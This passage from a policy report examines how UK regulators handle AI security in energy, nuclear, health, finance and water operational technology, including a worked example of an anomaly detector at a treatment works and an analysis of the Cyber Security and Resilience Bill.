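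Most of the advice is about controlling what a company buys and uses. Ofgem says a company cannot outsource responsibility for security, and should be able to find out from its supplier how an AI system fails. The company should document what data it exchanges with outside services and prevent employees from using AI tools without permission ("shadow AI"). It should also protect data sources such as weather stations, since false readings could distort a demand forecast.

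The guidance creates no new penalties, but using AI does not excuse a breach of existing rules. Ofgem can fine an energy company up to 10 per cent of its turnover for breaking a licence condition, including when an AI failure causes the breach. For a company with a turnover of £1 billion, that is £100 million, almost six times the maximum fine for breaching cyber security duties under the NIS Regulations.

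Energy UK (2025), which represents energy companies, objected to prescriptive wording in Ofgem's draft, such as an expectation that each organisation designate an AI officer. It wanted Ofgem to write that companies "could", rather than "should", consider a practice. It also questioned whether Ofgem had drawn its good practice from the industry's experience.

The objection about the officer is reasonable, since a small supplier with one chatbot may not need a separate post. But replacing "should" with "could" throughout would leave companies with little idea of what Ofgem expects. Operators would also have less to cite when trying to show that their measures were appropriate.

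Ofgem lets companies discuss uncertain cases in its AI Reg Lab, which it runs every four months, and has proposed a technical sandbox where they could test AI systems before using them on the live network. The UK government has consulted on baseline cyber requirements for every company that Ofgem licenses, and on bringing more gas and electricity companies within the NIS Regulations. Those changes would extend general security duties, rather than AI-specific rules, to more companies that use AI.

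#### Civil nuclear

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) first considered whether its existing approach could cope with AI. Research it commissioned in 2021 found the approach "fundamentally sound" but suggested improvements, according to ONR's policy paper. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* describes high-level principles that ONR has agreed with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators, which aim to let operators benefit from AI while maintaining adequate safety and security.

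In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency piloted a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use of AI before anyone deploys it. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that they concluded there was "limited established relevant good practice" for judging AI. This matters legally because British nuclear regulators use relevant good practice as a benchmark for what an operator can reasonably do about a risk. If ONR accepted EN 304 223 as good practice for AI security, operators would need a strong reason to do less.

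A second project lasted seven months and covered AI for computer vision and for classifying data. It examined how an operator could demonstrate that an application is safe and secure. Neither ETSI's standard nor the CAF explains in detail how to do this for a nuclear site. ONR (2026) published the project's findings in May.

ONR's *Artificial intelligence* says the regulator will "actively encourage" the deployment of AI at nuclear sites, and its *Regulatory sandboxing* gives the example of reducing hazards at old facilities sooner. A robot that can recognise waste containers might keep workers away from radiation, so refusing to allow it would also carry a risk. A general cyber security assessor would probably not be able to weigh the risk of refusing it against the risk of allowing it.

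#### Health

Hospitals in England report on their security through the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, which the health service has aligned with the CAF. NHS Digital tells organisations to assess risks on a schedule and whenever their systems or processes change significantly, but the toolkit does not prescribe a method for doing so.

A hospital that buys software to read stroke scans has made a significant change, so it would need to assess the risks. It could use ETSI's threat-modelling provision to decide what to cover, including altered scans and a poisoned model. If it did a more general assessment instead, it could overlook both, and an independent assessor would have to catch the omission.

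The same software may be a medical device, in which case the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates its safety and performance, while another authority oversees the hospital's network. An attack that altered scans on their way to the model would concern both authorities.

#### Finance and critical third parties

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share responsibility for financial firms. The PRA, which is part of the Bank, supervises banks and insurers, while the FCA supervises how firms treat customers and markets. Since May 2024, the PRA has expected larger banks to follow its principles for managing the risk of their models, including those that use AI. These principles are supervisory expectations, which have more force than Ofgem's good practice but are not rules.

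Finance also has binding rules for suppliers that many firms depend on. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament responded in 2023 by allowing the Treasury to designate suppliers as critical third parties. The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, and the first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026).

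The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK as critical third parties. The PRA, the Bank and the FCA oversee them jointly under rules they have already made. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026), the providers' obligations can include testing how their services would cope with disruption, reporting incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, and undergoing reviews by outside experts. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) adds that they must submit annual self-assessments.

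These duties are enforceable against companies that supply much of the computing power for AI, but they do not require those companies to secure AI models. They cover the "systemic services" that a provider supplies to the financial sector. If a bank runs a fraud-detection model on Microsoft's cloud, the regime helps keep the cloud running but does not establish whether someone poisoned the model. The bank keeps all its own duties for the services it outsources.

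In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers under the regime by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). All four companies designated in July are large cloud providers that also sell AI services, and none is a specialist AI developer. The Treasury expects to designate more companies over time. Designating a specialist developer would make sense if many banks came to depend on the same model, because a fault in it could affect all of them at once.

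The NIS Regulations have no such regime for suppliers to water companies or hospitals. A cloud provider has general duties as a digital service, but Ofgem cannot order it to test how a failure of its AI service would affect electricity networks. A network operator that wants such a test has to negotiate it in its contract, and a small customer of a very large supplier may not get one.

### Knowledge of the plant against fragmentation

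The best argument for sector regulators is that the harm from an AI failure depends on what the system is connected to. The same anomaly detector could protect a sewage pump, an electricity substation or a reactor's cooling system. A false alarm might send an engineer out to the pump, but it might lead an operator to shut down the reactor. Whoever decides how many missed attacks are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms needs to understand the plant.

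The UK government's *Energy sector cyber security strategy* reports "a significant shift in culture" since the NIS Regulations took effect in 2018. This is the government's assessment of its own policy and concerns cyber security in general, so it is only modest evidence that sector regulators will handle AI well.

Fragmentation is a bigger problem for suppliers than for most operators. A water company deals mainly with its own regulator, while a company selling the anomaly detector to several sectors has customers with different regulators. An energy customer might ask about the ETSI specification that Ofgem cites, a hospital might ask for evidence for the toolkit, and a nuclear site might want a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe). The supplier may have to describe the same tests of its model three times.

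Every regulator may also lack enough expertise. The energy strategy describes a significant shortage of people with both cyber and engineering skills, and few of those people are likely to know machine learning as well. If Ofgem, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the health department each tried to hire a team to evaluate AI models, they would compete with one another and with the companies they regulate.

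The CAF reduces fragmentation in ordinary cyber security because regulators use the same 41 outcomes, even though they set different targets. They have no equivalent for AI. Adding a common set of AI indicators, based on EN 304 223, would let a supplier prepare most of its evidence once, and each regulator could still decide how much protection its sector needs.

Evaluating widely used models is better suited to joint work than inspecting plants. One specialist team could test whether a language model resists prompt injection and share the results with every regulator, because resistance depends partly on the model itself. The Drinking Water Inspectorate is better placed to judge whether the water company should let that model cancel repair orders, since that depends on the company's pumps, staff and backup arrangements. Financial regulators already share oversight of their sector's largest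 cloud suppliers, and infrastructure regulators could do the same for AI suppliers without merging into a single cyber regulator. They would probably need new legal powers to make a supplier cooperate.

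## AI in industrial control systems

When a water company uses AI in its treatment works, the AI runs alongside the pumps, valves and chemical dosers that people's health depends on. Engineers call this equipment, and the computers that run it, operational technology (OT), which means hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. Security advice for office computers often does not suit OT.

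### How OT differs from office IT

Staff can restart a faulty office computer, but restarting the controller of a chlorine doser interrupts the dosing, so untreated water could leave the treatment works. The comparison below draws on the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency.

| | Office IT | OT |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Confidentiality and integrity of data | Human safety, then protection of the process |
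| Restarting a component | Usually acceptable | Often unacceptable |
| Software updates | Prompt, often automatic | Tested by vendor and operator, then installed in an outage planned days or weeks ahead |
| Timing | Some delay is tolerable | Responses are time-critical |
| Lifetime of equipment | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |

NIST regards any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is good practice in an office, but in a control room it could prevent an operator from stopping a pump in an emergency.

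Industrial equipment stays in use for so long that old security weaknesses persist. A controller from 2012 may have no encryption, error logs or password protection, and too little memory to add them. The energy sector still has legacy systems that were never meant to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the NCSC tells organisations to treat obsolete products as untrusted, and it counts up-to-date software as obsolete if it runs on an obsolete operating system. By that rule, a new AI model is obsolete if it is installed on a control-room computer with an obsolete operating system.

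Slow patching is a problem for AI because vendors often update their models. Suppose a vendor releases a new version every month, but the works can install changes only during two planned outages a year. The company would install two of the twelve versions and could run a model with a known flaw for six months. Running the model on a separate server that staff can update without stopping the works would shorten the wait, but ETSI's requirement that Developers provide security updates would not.

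Errors in OT also have physical effects. In October 2026, attackers manipulated refrigeration controls at French supermarkets, and temperatures in some units rose above 50°C, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. The retailers had to throw food away. The attackers targeted ordinary controls, but an AI model controlling the same equipment could cause the same damage.

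### From advice to automatic control

Engineers often use the Purdue model to divide a plant's systems into levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, the controllers that run them at level 1, control-room systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. The US cyber security agency CISA and its Australian counterpart wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the NCSC and six other agencies. According to the guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant.

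The level is only a rough guide to risk. It matters more what happens to the model's output, and how long anyone has to catch a mistake. At a water company, the uses might look like this:

| Use of AI | What happens to the output | What can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's demand | A planner uses it to schedule pumping | The planner, over several hours |
| Maintenance advice | An engineer decides whether to inspect a pump | The engineer, often over days |
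| Anomaly alarm | A control-room operator investigates | The operator, within minutes |
| Recommended chlorine dose | The operator accepts or rejects it | The operator, if they check |
| Closed-loop control | Software changes the dose by itself | Automatic limits, within seconds |

In closed-loop control of water chlorination, a controller repeatedly measures the chlorine level, compares it with a target and adjusts the dose to reduce the difference. If the target is 0.5 milligrams per litre and a faulty sensor reads 0.2 too low, the controller raises the dose until the sensor shows 0.5, when the water contains 0.7. Conventional controllers and those that use a learned model would both make this mistake, but engineers can usually work out in advance how a conventional controller will respond to any reading. The learned model may respond in unexpected ways to conditions absent from its training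 data.

Speed makes this worse. A model that adjusts the dose every 10 seconds makes 30 changes in the five minutes an operator might take to notice a problem. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

A model that only recommends doses can also end up controlling them in practice, because an operator who has accepted 500 good recommendations in a row may stop checking them.

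### What the joint principles ask

The nine agencies published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary and has four principles:

| Principle | What operators should do |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn its risks, agree who is responsible for what, and train staff to check its outputs |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Make a business case, protect plant data, question vendors and plan the integration |
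| Establish governance and assurance | Involve senior leaders, test away from the live plant first, and audit regularly |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Monitor and log the system, involve people in critical decisions, and be able to run without it |

The business case starts with whether the operator needs AI, since an established tool may do the job. The agencies' example is a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, so it can later judge whether the system was worth buying. It also requires false alarms to be "rare", but the agencies give no figure.

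CISA and its partners say that current AI standards are broadly suited to IT environments and list the lack of standards for operational technology as a difficulty. They still name ETSI's TS 104 223 among the top AI standards. Both judgements seem fair, because ETSI's provisions cover access control and supply chains well but set no requirements for physical safety or response times.

#### Language models and safety decisions

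The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They mean physical safety, so the advice covers deciding whether to shut off a leaking chlorine line, but not drafting a maintenance report. Their main reason is that a language model can invent plausible but false information. The randomness in its output also undermines safety testing, because a model that answered correctly in a test might later answer the same question differently.

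The advice is less clear about models that inform human decisions. During an incident, a language model might summarise 40 alarms for the operator and leave out the one about chlorine. The operator would still make the decision, but based on the model's selection. The agencies' concern about false information applies here too, so the screen should show the original alarms beside any summary. The agencies also suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including other sensors and their own senses.

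#### Data leaving the plant

AI vendors often want plant data to train their models. CISA and its partners prioritise protecting engineering records such as network diagrams and safety documents, which stay useful to an attacker for years. A pressure reading normally loses its value quickly, but a model trained on many such readings may retain the patterns in them. Operators should therefore find out where a vendor stores their data, who can see it, and whether a foreign government could demand it.

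The agencies prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the control network. The NCSC similarly wants every connection to start from inside that network, so that no port is left open to outsiders. Vendors should connect only when they have work to do, and through a broker, an intermediate system that monitors the session.

An ordinary outbound connection still carries replies back in, which an attacker could abuse. A data diode is hardware that physically passes data in only one direction, so it blocks those replies.

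### A hypothetical detector at a treatment works

A hypothetical water company runs a treatment works that supplies 250,000 people. Its existing alarms sound when a reading crosses a fixed limit, so they miss a dosing pump that is slowly failing while every reading stays within limits. A vendor offers an anomaly detector that monitors flow, pressure, tank levels and chlorine but cannot change anything at the works.

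The company first tries a simpler tool, an alarm that triggers when the chlorine level falls too fast. In this example, the alarm catches sudden faults but not slow ones. The company then specifies that the detector must warn of dosing faults at least two hours before the fixed alarms and raise no more than two false alarms a day. The NCSC recommends setting risk thresholds like these at the start and naming a senior person who owns the risk.

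#### Assets, threats and controls

| Asset | Threat | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | An intruder alters them, or a sensor drifts | Comparison with a second sensor and with samples taken by hand |
| Training data | Poisoned records, or a fault that nobody noticed during the recording period | Engineers check the period against repair records before training |
| Model file and alarm threshold | Someone swaps the file, or raises the threshold until no alarm sounds | Hash checks, and two people to approve each change |
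| Link out of the control network | An intruder uses it to reach the controllers | A data diode |
| Vendor's support access | Someone steals the vendor's login | Access to the detector's server only, through a broker, for agreed work |
| Diagrams and readings | A thief uses them to plan an attack | Storage on site, and a contract that forbids other uses |
| Operators' attention | False alarms teach them to ignore the detector | A limit on false alarms, and regular tests |

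The training data needs care even if nobody attacks it. If a valve was leaking throughout the month in which the company recorded "normal" operation, the detector will learn to treat the leak as normal.

The data diode prevents the detector from sending alarms to the operators' main screens inside the control network, where CISA and its partners would ideally show AI monitoring. The company could put a separate screen in the control room, which busy operators may overlook, or open a narrow channel for alarm messages, which an intruder could attack. The separate screen seems the better choice while the detector is unproven.

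#### Who has which role

Under the Code, the vendor is the Developer, and the water company is both the System Operator and the Data Custodian for its readings. The control-room staff are End-users. If the vendor also installs the detector under contract, it becomes a second System Operator.

Retraining the detector would make the company a Developer too. It is less clear whether changing the alarm threshold would, so the contract should state who may change it and who tests the result.

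The manufacturer of the works' control system has no role under the Code in this example, but it might withdraw support if the company installs other companies' software without its approval, as NIST warns some OT vendors do. The company should therefore ask the manufacturer before connecting anything to the system, even the diode.

#### Testing before use

The agencies recommend testing away from the live plant first. The company could replay a year of recorded readings, including past faults, and then run the detector silently beside the existing alarms for three months.

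A three-month trial would be long enough to measure false alarms but not what share of real faults the detector catches. With one real fault a month, the trial would include about three. A detector that catches only half of all faults would still catch all three one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). The company also needs simulated faults, which its engineers can add to a copy of the readings without affecting the works.

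### Three hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose the detector checks 10,000 readings a day and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of normal ones, and the works has one real event a month:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a day

10 × 30 = 300 false alarms a month

Even if the detector catches every real event, only one alarm in 301 is genuine. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 99.9 per cent of normal readings correctly. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, staff will spend 75 hours a month on false alarms.

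| Normal readings wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 0.02% | 60 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 0.001% | 3 | 25% |

The company's limit of two false alarms a day corresponds to the second row, so the detector would have to be five times better than it is. This is why CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real events. Test results can mislead a buyer who skips this comparison. The Singapore water testbed recorded 36 attacks in four days, so a detector's alarms will look far more trustworthy there than at a works with one event a month.

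One remedy is to sound the alarm only after three unusual readings in a row. At 10,000 readings a day, this delays the alarm by about 17 seconds, which hardly matters for a slowly failing pump. False positives aren't independent, since heavy rain or a pump restart can make readings look odd for an hour. If they were, the rule would cut them to 10,000 × 0.001³ = 0.00001 a day, or roughly one every 270 years. The real improvement would be much smaller, and the company would have to measure it on its own records. An attacker who knew the rule could also avoid the alarm by letting every third reading look normal.

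Raising the alarm threshold is simpler but makes the detector miss more events. If the change reduced its detection rate from 95 to 70 per cent, it would miss, on average, between three and four of the year's twelve events instead of fewer than one.

#### What this means for human oversight

An operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. Even a diligent operator could start doing this, because after weeks of false alarms people assume the next one is probably false too.

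ETSI's requirement for technical measures to support human oversight would apply here. Sotiropoulos warns that poor measures can overburden reviewers. He recommends testing whether people judge AI outputs correctly, and suggests that a fraud-detection company rank its alerts by risk and show the main reasons for each. Both suggestions would suit a treatment works.

The company could test its operators by adding simulated faults to the detector's data feed and recording how many they act on. A supervisor who knows about the test can step in before anyone changes a real dose. The company should not measure operators by their overall accuracy, since an operator who ignored every alert would score 99.7 per cent.

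ETSI sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that produces 300 a month could still conform. It does require System Operators to tell End-users about a system's limitations, which surely include its false-alarm rate. The company would also benefit from writing its limit of two false alarms a day into the contract.

### Falling back to manual operation

The NCSC advises organisations to ask whether operations can continue manually when a connection fails, and whether they have a clear and tested procedure. Working without the detector is fairly easy because its output is only advisory. The works would rely on its fixed alarms, and staff would take chlorine samples by hand every hour. At 20 minutes a sample, this adds up to eight hours of work a day, so the company needs someone on call to do the sampling.

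CISA and its partners also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The company might switch the detector off when:

- no data arrives for 10 minutes
- it raises more than 20 alarms in a day
- it misses a simulated fault that it caught before
- the model file's hash changes and nobody can explain why

The shift supervisor should be able to do this without asking the vendor.

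The agencies also warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, so the company could run one shift a month without the detector to keep staff in practice. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 per cent of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). A US industry coalition that wants more spending on OT security cited the figure, which may not apply to British water companies.

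Fallback becomes harder if the company later lets a model set the chlorine dose. Switching the doser off is not safe, because untreated water would reach people's homes. Holding the last dose works only until the flow changes. A better design keeps a conventional controller in charge and treats the model's output as a request:

dose = min(max(requested dose, lower limit), upper limit)

If the dose is limited to between 0.3 and 0.8 milligrams per litre, a request from the model for 5 would produce a dose of 0.8. The limits must be set in the conventional controller, where the model cannot change them. An attacker who controlled the model could still hold the dose at 0.8, but could not poison anyone by raising it to 5. If the model stops responding, the controller goes back to dosing in proportion to the flow. This follows the agencies' advice that any AI-enabled process should be able to revert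 to traditional automation or manual control.

ETSI's standard is weaker on this point because its recovery provisions cover restoring the AI system. A company could meet the standard with a plan that restores the detector in two weeks but does not explain how to run the works in the meantime. The general duty of continuity under the NIS Regulations probably fills this gap for an operator of this size.

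### What to log

Besides the system and user actions that ETSI requires operators to log, CISA and its partners want a record of the AI system's inputs and outputs. For the detector, the company could record:

- every reading it received, with the time
- its anomaly score, the threshold and the model version
- each alarm, who dealt with it and what they decided
- every change to the model or its settings, and every vendor session
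- any period when the detector was off

This takes little space. At 200 bytes per reading, 10,000 readings a day come to 2 MB, or about 730 MB a year.

The control system keeps its own record of the readings, which staff can compare with the detector's copy each week. A difference would show that the data changed on its way to the detector. The comparison would miss a false reading from the sensor because it would appear in both copies, so the samples taken by hand remain useful.

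The agencies want logs to identify the AI system separately from people and other machines. This matters little for a detector that only raises alarms. If a model later sets the dose, investigators will need to know whether the model or the operator made a given change.

### Whether to keep AI off control networks

Some security specialists would avoid these problems by keeping AI away from OT. Rowe's *Principles for AI use in OT* quotes a commentator who supports read-only feeds out of OT but would discourage AI on anything connected to OT. CISA and its partners also prefer one-way feeds, but accept AI inside the plant if the operator has made a business case and prepared a fallback. Some of the companies that contributed to their guidance, such as Darktrace, sell AI-based monitoring for OT and would have lost business if the agencies had advised against it.

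British regulators and agencies also see benefits in connecting OT. The nuclear regulator encourages the use of AI, and the NCSC lists predictive maintenance and real-time analytics among the "significant operational benefits" of connected OT. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) accepts that AI can make OT more efficient and resilient while giving attackers more targets.

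Keeping AI separate is worth the cost if the yearly benefit the company gives up, B, is smaller than the expected harm it avoids:

B < Δp × L

Here Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of a serious incident, and L is the loss from one. Suppose, using invented figures, that letting a model control the chlorine dose would save £200,000 a year more than letting it only advise, and that a serious incident would cost the company £20 million. Separation is then worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by more than one percentage point. If harm to households raises the loss to £100 million, the threshold falls to 0.2 percentage points. The whole argument depends on Δp, but none of these organisations estimates it.

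However, many uses of AI do not require this choice. A demand forecast, a maintenance prediction and the hypothetical detector all need data from the plant but no control over it. They keep most of their value behind a data diode, and the main drawbacks are that staff need a separate screen and must install updates by hand. Separation is clearly worthwhile for these uses, although it only stops the AI system from becoming a way into the plant and does not stop a detector from giving bad advice.

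Closed-loop control is the hard case for separating an AI model from the control system, because separation removes the entire benefit of letting the model act. Water treatment changes slowly enough for a person to approve most adjustments, so a water company would lose little by using the model only for advice. An electricity network may need a response within a second, which is too fast for human approval, so the case for letting AI control it within fixed limits is stronger.

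Operators may not always get to choose whether to use AI. CISA and its partners point out that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to ask whether the device can run on site without one, and to make sure they can switch the AI features off. A water company should settle both points before it signs a contract, since it may keep the device for 15 years.

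## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would bring larger data centres, IT contractors and some suppliers under the NIS Regulations. It would also give ministers powers to investigate incidents caused by AI agents. The Bill had not become law by 1 December 2026. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government promised that day to pass it and to table a further amendment.

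### Passage and timing

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. MPs completed their first examination of it on 16 June 2026, and the Lords received it the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers began their committee stage on 1 September, held their report stage on 26 October and passed the Bill at third reading on 2 November. The Commons debated it again in late November. The promised amendment meant that the text was not yet final, because both Houses must agree on identical wording before a Bill can become an Act.

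That amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was responding to an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigations were continuing.

*Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the defence and security trade body ADS, explains that the Bill will take effect in phases, rather than all at once on Royal Assent. Many measures also need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. A water company can therefore prepare for the general duties now, but cannot yet look up all the details.

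### Data centres

Data centres have had CNI status since 2024, but this does not bring them under the NIS Regulations. The Bill would extend the Regulations to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt (MW), according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. The threshold is 10 MW for an enterprise data centre, which serves only the organisation that runs it.

These figures refer to the power that the computers can draw, so AI equipment reaches them with fewer racks than ordinary servers do. A rack of current AI servers can use more than 100 kilowatts, so ten racks would reach 1 MW. Ordinary servers using 8 kilowatts a rack would need 125 racks.

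Whether the Bill covers a data centre depends on who uses it as well as its size. A company that rents out space in a 5 MW centre would be in scope, but a bank that runs its own systems in an identical centre would not, nor would an AI developer that trains only its own models in an 8 MW centre. If the developer also sells access to those models from the same building, its status is less clear, because its customers are buying answers from a model rather than space for their equipment.

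Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that a data centre includes its supporting infrastructure, such as electricity supply, cooling and security systems. An operator that lets an AI model control its cooling would therefore have to manage the risk of that model failing. The operator would probably not have to check customers' servers for poisoned models, because customers' models are not part of the service the centre provides.

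In August 2026 Baroness Kidron proposed a test based on consequences. Her amendment would cover a data centre of any size if Ofcom, the communications regulator, considered an incident there likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). The proposal has a sound basis, because a 0.5 MW centre that hosts anomaly detectors for six water companies could matter more than a 3 MW centre that renders films. But a company would have to wait for Ofcom to decide how important its centre is, whereas it can work out the centre's electrical capacity before building. The Bill's powers over critical suppliers could also cover the smaller centre.

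### Managed service providers and load controllers

A managed service provider (MSP) provides ongoing management of other organisations' IT. At the Lords' second reading on 14 July, the government gave remote IT support and managing cyber threats as examples, and stressed that MSPs have "deep access into their customers’ systems", according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. The Bill would bring medium and large MSPs, but not small ones, under the supervision of the data protection regulator.

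An AI company could become an MSP without thinking of itself as one. If it is contracted to keep a hospital's servers running and uses an AI agent to do the work, the agent has much the same access to the hospital, and effect on it, as a human contractor would. A company that sells the hospital a model and has no further involvement would not be an MSP. The vendor of the treatment works detector described earlier is a borderline case if it monitors the detector remotely, because it looks after a single application rather than the operator's IT in general.

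Many organisations could come to rely on the same agent, so one mistake could affect all of them. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records an amendment that would limit how many customers an MSP could serve, using a "critical risk threshold" for each part of the economy. A limit would reduce the damage from a single failure, but the number of customers is a crude measure of that damage. One hospital that lets an agent manage its network depends on it more than ten hospitals that use it to reset passwords.

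Large load controllers are companies that can remotely control at least 300 MW of demand from consumer appliances. A home car charger typically draws about 7 kilowatts, so a company would reach the threshold with roughly 43,000 chargers:

300,000 kilowatts ÷ 7 kilowatts ≈ 43,000

Such a company might use a model to decide when to charge the cars. If an attacker fed the model false electricity prices and the model started every charger at once, demand would jump by 300 MW. The Bill would require the company that controls the chargers to manage this risk. A firm that only sold the company price forecasts would not be a load controller.

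### Critical suppliers

The Bill's broadest route to regulating AI developers is through the customers they supply. Regulators could designate a supplier as critical if an incident that stopped it from supplying goods or services would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in any part of the UK. A supplier would have duties under this route only after designation, and ministers would set those duties in regulations.

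The supplier of the water company's pump assistant seems unlikely to be designated. If the supplier went offline, engineers could return to scheduled inspections, and the water would keep flowing. A supplier would be a much stronger candidate if an electricity network needed its model every minute and had no replacement ready. A supplier is less critical when its customer has a better fallback, so a regulator has to examine both companies.

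The designation test concerns disruption to supply, so it is poorly suited to backdoors. A poisoned detector would keep running and producing ordinary output, and the supplier would appear to be delivering what it had promised. A regulator could still designate the supplier because of what would happen if the detector failed, but it would have to consider failures that do not visibly interrupt the service.

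The UK government has also promised regulations on managing supply-chain risk, which may give operators more specific duties towards suppliers that no regulator has designated. It gives contractual requirements, security checks and continuity plans as examples of suitable measures. These regulations could do more for AI security than designation, because they would apply to a small AI vendor as soon as an operator bought from it.

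The table brings these routes together with the cloud route, which already exists under the NIS Regulations.

| Route | An AI company would probably be in scope if | It would probably be out of scope if |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | It rents out space in a 2 MW centre | It only trains its own models in an 8 MW centre |
| Managed service | It is medium-sized or large, and its agents run customers' IT under a continuing contract | It is small, or it sells a model that customers run themselves |
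| Load control | Its software can switch 300 MW of home appliances | It sells forecasts to the company that does the switching |
| Critical supplier | A regulator designates it because an essential service could not manage without it | Its customers can easily work without it |
| Cloud service | It sells scalable access to a model over the internet | It delivers the model as a file |

The Bill excludes some sectors. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*, the Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp asked why it includes some organisations and not others, and pointed to the pandemic as a guide to which ones are essential. Food is an obvious gap, and Narayan wrote to MPs in July to explain its exclusion. An AI system that controls a supermarket's refrigerators would therefore not count as part of an essential service, even though a failure could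 ruin a lot of food. The Bill would let ministers add sectors later without another Act.

### Reporting deadlines, fines and ransoms

Felix's *Building a resilient nation* sets out a 24-hour deadline for an initial notification and a 72-hour deadline for a full report. If staff at the water company discovered at 9 a.m. on Monday that an AI agent had shut down the system that controls its pumps, they would have to notify the regulator by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and send the full report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The initial notification needs little more than the fact of the outage, but the full report would be difficult to write without a record of the agent's inputs and tool use.

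The reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, which weakens the rule for AI. Poisoned models and evaded detectors can go unnoticed for months. A company that reads its logs once a month could discover an incident four weeks late, report it the same day and still meet the deadline. The effectiveness of the reporting duty therefore depends on monitoring duties elsewhere, such as those in the CAF.

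In September the government widened the test for reporting incidents. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that companies will have to consider a broader range of data when deciding whether an incident is reportable. More AI incidents could become reportable as a result, since an attack on a model may corrupt or expose data without interrupting the service.

The maximum fine, now £17 million, would become £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The higher limit applies once turnover passes £425 million. A water company with a turnover of £600 million could be fined up to £24 million, and a technology company with a turnover of £50 billion up to £2 billion. The change matters most for the largest suppliers, for which £17 million is a small sum.

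In December 2026 the government announced a separate measure that would bar public bodies and CNI operators from paying ransoms, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*. Ministers planned to present it in the National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December. If criminals encrypted a treatment works' detector and its training data, the company could not pay for the decryption key and would need its own backup. ETSI only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, but the ban would make it much riskier to ignore that recommendation.

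The ban would also cover extortion that involves only stolen data. If a thief copied the detector's weights and threatened to publish them, the operator could not lawfully pay a ransom to prevent it. The operator's best response would be to retrain the detector and assume that attackers have the old version.

### High-risk vendors

Ordinary security duties do not deal well with a supplier that a hostile state might control. The supplier's product may pass every test and still be dangerous because of what the state could later order the supplier to do. Felix lists a power for the Secretary of State to issue binding directions on national security grounds that would override other regulations. A minister could presumably use this power to make a water company stop using a particular vendor's AI product.

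The government did something similar in telecoms in 2022, when it used separate powers to order network operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Operators had years to comply because the equipment was physical and spread across the country. Deleting a model takes minutes, but replacing it could take months if staff have to retrain and retest the new one on the plant's own data.

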